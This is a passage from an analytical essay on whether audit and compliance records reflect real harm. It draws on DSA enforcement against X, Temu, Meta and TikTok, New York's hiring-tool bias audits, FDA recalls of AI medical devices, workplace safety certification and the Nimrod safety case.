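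X could have predicted this, because BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises that auditors should often give no conclusion on a duty the Commission is investigating. In the first round, auditors had followed this advice for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They reason that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. Albert thinks they also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

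The argument about evidence is weak, though the fear is understandable. An audit opinion covers what the auditor found in the evidence it had, and the auditor can state that an investigation is open and that its outcome may differ. FTI gave its opinions despite an open investigation. If the other firms keep declining, the public will get no audit opinion, possibly for years, on the duties the regulator has most reason to worry about. Albert cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the DSA allows auditors to decline in this way. The Commission had not settled the question when Albert wrote.

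X may have had other reasons for the change. The DSA doesn't require a company to keep its auditor, some other EU rules require companies to change theirs periodically, and AliExpress also changed auditors. Still, the switch meant that FTI's negative opinions counted in the 2024 average, while the opinions BDO didn't give were apparently left out of the 2025 average. If a regulator had assigned auditors at random, as in Gujarat, X couldn't have chosen a firm that it could expect not to give opinions.

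### Temu's chargers and baby toys

The Commission's investigations allow a more direct comparison between the reports and what happens on the platforms. They can't show how many risk reports are wrong overall, because the Commission picks platforms it already suspects. By KPMG's count in January 2026, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. Three of the investigations had ended, two with binding promises from the company and one with a €120 million fine on X for breaking transparency rules.

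The clearest case about a risk report is Temu, a Chinese online marketplace. On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined it €200 million for failing to assess the risk of illegal products properly. This is a final decision and not a preliminary finding. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes three faults in Temu's 2024 risk assessment:

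- Temu used general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service.
- It seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products.
- It didn't properly assess how its recommender systems, and the influencers it paid to promote products, could spread them.

The first fault probably helped cause the second. A supplier would make the same mistake if it estimated the errors of its CV tool from a survey of hiring software in general, because its own tool could be much worse than average.

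To check the risk assessment, the Commission had an independent organisation buy and test products from Temu. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could come off and choke a child. Data from customs and market authorities also showed high rates of illegal products in the categories they tested. The decision faults Temu for lacking solid evidence, but the announcement gives no percentages. The testers chose particular kinds of product, so their results don't show what share of all products on Temu is illegal.

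Temu disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports Temu's argument that the decision was about its first assessment and "does not reflect the current state of our systems". Temu has a point about timing, since nearly two years is a long time for an online service. But the risk report was supposed to warn the authorities in 2024, when customers were buying the chargers. The first DSA audit didn't help either, because Temu had not published one by December 2025, a month after most other platforms had published theirs.

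On 26 October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct the problem. Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform, use "reliable metrics" to see whether its measures work, and look for weaknesses in its moderation. It will also study whether its recommender systems spread illegal products and whether sellers manipulate its features to promote them. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu has four months to produce an interim risk assessment covering the six months to 30 November. The Commission could check the assessment by repeating the test purchases. Close agreement between Temu's new estimate and the test results would be much better evidence than more documentation of its procedures. Three other parts of the investigation, including one on addictive design, were still open when the Commission imposed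 the fine.

### Preliminary findings on Meta and TikTok

Meta's case is different because the company did identify the problem, scam advertisements, in its risk reports. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from these adverts, many of which use AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures who seem to have made money from an investment. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of such adverts were shown billions of times in the EU, and the risk "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four yearly reports.

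In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta didn't properly assess how likely and severe the risk was, or sufficiently assess particular tactics that scammers had used repeatedly. The Commission also provisionally found that Meta failed to detect fake accounts that post scam adverts in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. If the Commission confirms these findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue in 2025 was more than $200 billion, so the maximum fine could exceed $12 billion.

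Meta "firmly" rejects the findings. It says it removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams and 159 million adverts in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). It also says it verifies advertisers, works with the police and uses AI to detect adverts that impersonate celebrities.

The risk could stay the same even if Meta worked harder every year, because scammers adapt. But the number of removals doesn't show that Meta's measures work, since the same number could be 99% of scam adverts or only half. ECNL makes the same objection to TikTok's figures for illegal content. A better measure would be the share of all advert views that go to scams, estimated from a random sample and published every year. Readers could then see whether Meta had kept scams under control or neglected them over the four reports that listed the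 same risk.

The Commission opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024, and in the first round of audits the auditors gave no opinion on how Facebook and Instagram assessed and reduced their systemic risks.

In November 2026, the Commission also reached preliminary findings on TikTok's "For You" feed, which recommends videos similar to those a user has already watched (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Someone who watches a few videos about sadness or body image may get a long sequence of them. In the Commission's preliminary view, TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor took effective measures against it. In February, TikTok had called earlier preliminary findings about its addictive design "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

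These findings would have been hard to predict from the audit results. In KPMG's comparison for 2025, no platform received a negative opinion on the DSA's specific rules for recommender systems. Those rules require a platform to explain its recommender and offer a version that doesn't use profiling. A platform can do both and still repeatedly recommend sad videos to a lonely teenager.

### Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, some X users had Grok alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual positions. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 of the images depicted child sexual abuse.

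The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January 2026. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised". It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced them, and whether X submitted a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform. Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided on 3 December.

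The special assessment covers features with a "critical impact". When auditors reviewed this duty in 2024, they recommended policies and staff training. The case of Grok suggests that it would have been more useful to ask which features needed an assessment and whether the company had done it before launch. If X wrote no assessment, an auditor who checked only existing files could have missed the omission.

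According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), X accepts in its latest risk report that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but mostly treats this as a risk from images made elsewhere. If that summary is fair, X was still playing down the risk from its own chatbot ten months after the investigation began. Scott and Jahangir searched the reports with a tool they built, and they warn that it can miss passages with different wording.

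### The reports of late 2026

Some of the 2026 reports had not appeared by 1 December, but the published ones show two clear changes. First, most companies now compare their protection of children with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Meta says it has "fully integrated" them. Snapchat added two risks to its list: children under 13 using the service and criminals recruiting children. The guidelines aren't binding, but they give auditors something more specific to test than the general duty to protect minors.

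Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors. It argues that checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, so at least one company has kept a critical auditor.

Second, generative AI appears throughout the reports. In 2025 most companies called AI an emerging threat. Google has now added risks from people turning to AI when they are thinking about suicide or self-harm, and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. AliExpress, which the Commission has fined €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, says AI has made fake reviews much harder to spot.

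These additions make the lists of risks more complete, but Scott and Jahangir point out that the documents still don't address whether the companies keep people safe. TikTok, for example, reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically, but it is unclear how many AI-generated videos went unlabelled. TikTok could estimate this by having people check a random sample of unlabelled videos. If 20 out of 1,000 were AI-generated, about 2% of all unlabelled videos would be too, which on a platform with billions of videos would mean tens of millions.

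## Do better compliance records go with less harm?

The Commission could check Temu's risk report against test purchases, but a few investigated platforms can't show whether companies with better records generally cause less harm. To answer that question for CV tools, a researcher would need a large group of similar tools that employers use to fill similar jobs, and a score for the quality of each supplier's file. The scores would preferably come from readers who didn't know how the tools had performed, because people find faults in a file more easily once they know the product failed.

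She would then have to count both the harms and the uses. A tool that wrongly rejects 200 people a year is bad if it assesses 2,000 qualified applicants and fairly good if it assesses 100,000.

The hardest part is separating the effect of the file from the effect of the company that wrote it. A careful supplier probably tests its tool more and also writes a better file, so its tool may do less harm even if the file makes no difference. In that case, forcing careless suppliers to write longer files would not reduce harm. The researcher could rule this out by requiring a random half of the suppliers to keep a full file, then comparing wrongful rejections between the two groups two years later. The Gujarat experiment did something similar with pollution auditors.

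No study of AI appears to meet all these conditions. Older industries lack good evidence too. Some British industries have long relied on safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Yet Habli and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Cases*, were still asking which research methods could show that safety cases work.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's law on hiring tools, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, should have supplied some of the missing figures. Since it took effect in July 2023, an employer may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates the ratio used in the four-fifths rule for sex, race and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio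 of 0.4 has met the requirement, though other discrimination laws still apply to the employer.

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search employers' websites for these summaries as a job applicant would, for up to half an hour per employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Of 391 employers, 18 had posted a bias audit and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool.

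The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used such tools. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets any of these conditions, so two companies could use the same tool and only one of them might publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. A researcher therefore can't take the first step in a comparison, which is to sort the city's employers into those that obey the law and those that don't.

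The published audits looked good, with only nine of their 386 ratios below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results had a strong reason not to publish them. The fine for not publishing is up to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case worth much more. In a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 but removed it before the students began their search.

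For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This looks much worse than nine out of 386, partly because each audit contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough to count the whole audit.

### Why the ratio can't show fairer hiring

Even if every employer published its ratios, they wouldn't show whether hiring in New York had become fairer, partly because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass a tool's screening, which gives a ratio of 0.80, and another 50 applicants don't state their sex. If those 50 were all women and none passed, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio would be 0.53. If they were all women and all passed, the ratio would be 1.20.

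Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios would have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this case is unlikely, because all of these applicants would have to belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the share fell to 28%.

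Another problem is that the audit may measure a different decision from the one the employer makes. If a tool gives scores, the auditor reports how many people in each group scored above the median. An employer with thousands of applicants may interview only the top tenth. The figures below are for an invented tool that scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

| | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
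| Score above the median | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Score in the top tenth | 140 | 60 | 0.43 |

The employer would publish the first row, but the second row decides who gets an interview.

The data may not come from that employer either, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, or use test data if they have too little real data. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit in which a random-number function had generated the applicants' scores, so the result could not be used to assess the tool.

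Researchers would need the same measurement from before and after the law took effect to see a change over time. Employers didn't have to publish anything before July 2023, and the later audits are hard to compare because they often don't identify the version of the tool. Of the 25 audit reports from 2023 in the collection, only 13 were followed by another in 2024. An employer's results could also improve without any more women getting interviews. If it cut the men's pass rate from 50% to 40% and left the women's at 40%, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would rise from 0.80 to 1.00.

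### Two complaints in two years

New York City received two complaints about hiring tools in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's article. That count is almost useless as a measure of harm because applicants often don't know that a tool screened them, as the State Comptroller pointed out in an announcement that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants who did know also had trouble complaining. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city, only three reached the right place.

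The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how New York City enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In December 2025 he called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems.

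The city agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI carries out these bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. More enforcement should produce more published audits, but they would have the same gaps unless the city also changed what auditors must report.

Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The ban targets discrimination directly rather than paperwork, but researchers would still need data to find out whether it worked.

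### Recalled medical devices

Medical devices offer better data because the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device and a database of recalls. Most AI devices reach the American market through the "510(k)" route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't require a new trial on patients.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices whose summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, adjusted for company type, year and medical specialty. For example, if 3% of devices with reported validation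 had a recall, about 8% of those without it would.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026), a follow-up, found a weaker link. It covered 903 devices up to August 2024, so its sample must overlap heavily with the first study's, and it is not an independent replication.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Modelled chance of recall within a year |
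|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% |

In the raw figures, devices without a study were three times as likely to have a recall. The last column gives estimates from a statistical model for one typical device, a radiology product that combines software with hardware and has no safety problem on record. For that device, the estimated chance of a recall is only about a third higher without a study. Much of the raw difference may therefore come from other features of the devices. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone.

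The model's estimates are also very uncertain. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls occur in two groups, was 1.39 for devices with missing information, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52. That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. Ren and colleagues still count this as an increased risk because their rule required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. Their conclusion that missing evidence goes with more recalls is plausible, but this result supports it less firmly than they suggest in their summary.

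The adjustment could also hide part of a real effect. The model adjusts for problems that people reported after a device went on sale, such as unexpected results. If poor testing causes those problems and they cause recalls, the adjustment leaves some of the harm from poor testing out of the estimate.

Neither study measures the quality of a company's records very well, because a public summary may leave out a study that the manufacturer did or mention it with hardly any detail. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), the source of Ren's data, shows that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, and only four of those 13 included details of the study's design.

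Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. They show that the manufacturer or the FDA noticed a fault, but not how many patients it hurt. The same fault is much more likely to be noticed in a program that is used more. If two programs each miss one brain bleed in 1,000, one that reads 1,000 scans with bleeds a year will miss about one, while one that reads 100,000 will miss about 100. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may press such companies to launch products too early. Larger sales could also explain the difference, but neither study counted how often doctors used each device.

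### Certified workplaces had fewer injuries

The best evidence that a management standard can reduce harm comes from workplace safety. OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, set requirements for how an organisation manages risks to workers' health and safety, as ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI risks. OHSAS 18001 did not require any particular level of safety, as the certification company LRQA notes in *The Future in Focus*.

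In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury figures for American workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces would have overstated the standard's effect on safety.

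To avoid this, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. Suppose both groups start with 50 injuries a year, and the uncertified group falls to 45 while the certified group falls to 36. The certified group would presumably have fallen to 45 without certification, so the estimated effect of certification is the drop from 45 to 36, which is 20%. The researchers estimated a reduction of that size for all injuries and illnesses, and a 24% reduction for cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work.

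This is much closer to a proper test than anything available for AI, but the workplaces chose whether to get certified. A new manager who cared about safety might have applied for the certificate and replaced the dangerous machines in the same year, and the estimated effect of certification would then include the effect of replacing the machines. The injury figures also come from employers, who could have become better or worse at recording injuries.

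The researchers obtained just over 1,300 certifications from ten certification bodies, according to the podcast *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*, and their analysis covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI. The study did not use random assignment, so it does not justify the claim by BSI, which sells certification, that the research was able to "conclusively prove" the benefits of such a standard. Earlier, smaller studies had found both good and bad effects, according to LRQA, which is another reason for caution.

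The result may not carry over to a CV-screening tool, because an employer rarely finds out about a wrongful rejection. When a worker loses a finger, the manager knows that day and can look for the cause. A management standard that helps people act on visible harms may do much less about wrongful rejections.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe. The year before, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the aircraft.

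Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how each organisation handled the hazard. BAE Systems listed the danger of fire from the hot pipe as hazard H73, but didn't assess it properly and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". BAE left 40% of all the hazards open but gave its customer the impression that the work was finished. The Ministry's team then classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

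The Nimrod safety case existed, listed the hazard and had the right signatures, so it would have passed a check for only those three things. But Haddon-Cave calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who wrote it assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

One disaster can't show how often safety cases fail, and investigators rarely study the safety cases of aircraft that haven't crashed. The rules requiring military safety cases dated only from 2002, as the consultancy Risktec points out in *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, so other industries may have done better. But the Nimrod loss is also evidence in favour of good records, because Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented it.

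### How records and results come apart

People tend to measure what is easy to measure, such as New York's ratio or the procedures that the platforms' auditors checked. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave recalls a witness at an inquiry into a British train crash who complained that auditors chased "paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

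Michael Power, the accounting scholar who described the "audit explosion", developed this criticism in his 1997 book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. He argues that auditors often can't judge an organisation's work, so they check its systems for controlling that work. The audit becomes a ritual in that it reassures people whether or not the work has improved. If the allegations against Delve are true, its customers paid for reassurance that was based on hardly any checking.

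Power's account fits the Nimrod case well, since three organisations completed the procedure without anyone dealing with the fire risk. But injuries appear to have fallen where OHSAS auditors checked management systems, which counts against a stronger version of the account, that auditing management systems never improves the work.

Records also become unreliable when people write them to justify a decision they have already made. If the CV tool's supplier has announced a launch date, the team writing the file will look for reasons to call the risk acceptable. Haddon-Cave describes many safety cases as self-fulfilling, because the people writing them set out to argue that a system is safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. He cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly's description of the "apologetic" safety case, which follows the pattern "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's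 OK because...". Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that people writing them would start with the dangers.

An unrecorded hazard is harder to notice than a weak argument. New York's audits cover sex and race but not disability or age, so a tool that rejects people who took two years off because of illness could still have perfect ratios for sex and race. A reviewer who checks that each listed risk has a control and a test result won't notice a risk that isn't listed. People who work with the system are more likely to notice the gap, but nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

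Finally, the system or its use can change after someone approves it. Designers had altered the Nimrod in about 1979 and 1989, and both changes contributed to the fire. Haddon-Cave complains that safety cases for old aircraft describe them as designed, ignoring wear and later maintenance problems. For medical AI, the change may be in how people use it. Ren and colleagues identified 31 devices with reports of problems in use, such as doctors not using the software as the manufacturer expected. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of these (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). Misuse may not have caused the recalls, since a serious fault can lead to both reports and a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

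### What the writers can learn

The main reply to Power is that writing a record can reveal faults even if no outsider reads it. Haddon-Cave accepts this. Despite his findings, he calls safety cases "invaluable" and wants them to aid thinking. At the train-crash inquiry, senior executives said their employees' contributions to the safety case had been surprisingly valuable. Clone Systems also found gaps by rehearsing a security report.

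This benefit depends on who writes the file and when. A consultant who writes the CV tool's file after launch will mostly learn how to complete the form. If the head of testing writes it with two recruiters before the release, one of them may mention that nobody has time to read the low-scoring CVs, and the supplier can still change the design.

It also depends on whether finding a bad result would hurt the company. Wright and colleagues describe "deliberate ignorance", in which a company avoids research that could expose it to legal risk. New York's law may encourage this. The employers who paid for audits but didn't publish them at least learned how their tools performed. Outsiders can't tell whether those employers then fixed the tools, stopped using them or carried on as before. American federal agencies could protect employers from liability over audits that a local law requires, but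 Wright and colleagues note that none has offered to. Such protection would probably make more bad results public, but also make it harder for rejected applicants to sue over them.
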